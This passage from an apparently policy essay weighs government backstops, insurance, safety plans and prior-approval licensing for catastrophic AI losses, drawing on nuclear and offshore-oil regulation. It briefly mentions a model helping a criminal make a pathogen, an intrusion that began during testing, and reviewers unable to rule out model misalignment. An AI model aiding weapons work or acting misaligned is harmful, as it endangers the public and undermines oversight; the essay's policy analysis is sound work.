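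CSIS would delay the backstop until a national incident database had produced enough data to set the amounts. Waiting makes sense for ordinary failures, but data on errors such as wrong invoices would be little help in estimating the chance of a $100 billion loss. Trout and colleagues want preparations to begin before a disaster, because insurers withdrew suddenly after September 11. As part of that, Congress could decide early which events qualify and who certifies them. CSIS suggests limiting the scheme to a defined category of foundation-model failure, but that could exclude a case in which a model helps a criminal make a pathogen, because the model may have worked as its user intended.

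A company that expects a government rescue has less reason to avoid needing one, so a backstop can affect behaviour even if it is never used. CSIS overlooks this when it says an unused backstop would cost nothing. But the government would probably step in after a catastrophe anyway, and Trout and colleagues argue that if it promises to do so openly, it can demand premiums and security measures in return. The government could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, which no private assessor could produce.

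### When no payment could repair the harm

None of this money would help after human extinction, and compensation is a poor remedy for mass death. These catastrophes have to be prevented, and a company's own safety plan is one place to start. Before anyone knows the results, the plan can commit the developer to running particular tests and to stopping if the results are bad. Insurers can make compliance a condition of cover, and employees can point to the plan when managers want to continue despite bad results.

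A safety plan is much weaker if the company that wrote it also decides whether it has complied. OpenAI staff let testing continue after the warning of 27 June. A written rule would have helped only if it had required them to stop testing and someone had enforced it. The maximum penalty under California's law is $1 million, about 18 hours' revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue.

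Britain's offshore regulator has a stronger power: an oil platform cannot operate until the regulator accepts its safety plan. Prior approval for frontier AI would require an agency with access to unreleased models and their test results, enough experts to check them, and the authority to refuse. Developers would need approval before risky internal tests as well as before release, since the Hugging Face intrusion began in a test. Downloadable models would need approval before publication because the developer can't recall them afterward.

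The agency would also need to decide how much evidence is enough. METR's reviewers thought the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found the company's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. A regulator with the same evidence could approve the models on a best guess, which might let a dangerous model through, or block them until testing improved. Blocking could hold back many safe models, which is the drawback Kapoor and Narayanan emphasise.

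Trout points out that a government agency, like insurers, would struggle to assess AI because most of the expertise is inside the AI companies. Relying on insurers could make this worse if it left the government with little reason to develop its own expertise. But insurers and the government can also support each other. Car insurers, for example, promoted the airbag and then lobbied the government to require it.

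### Which side the layered scheme supports

Sceptics can fairly claim that a layered scheme uses familiar tools. Liability, insurance and shared funds could plausibly cover AI losses into the low tens of billions of dollars, although the insurance on sale in 2026 covers far less. But ordinary commercial incentives would not produce such a scheme. Governments would have to compel developers to join and decide who pays when the private money runs out.

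For larger losses, the nuclear example supports the critics. Private insurers would not cover reactors on their own, and even now they cover only the first $500 million. An operator also needs a federal licence to run a reactor, so the United States has never relied on Price-Anderson alone to keep nuclear power safe. A government that copied only the insurance layers for AI would leave out licensing, which applies before an accident happens.
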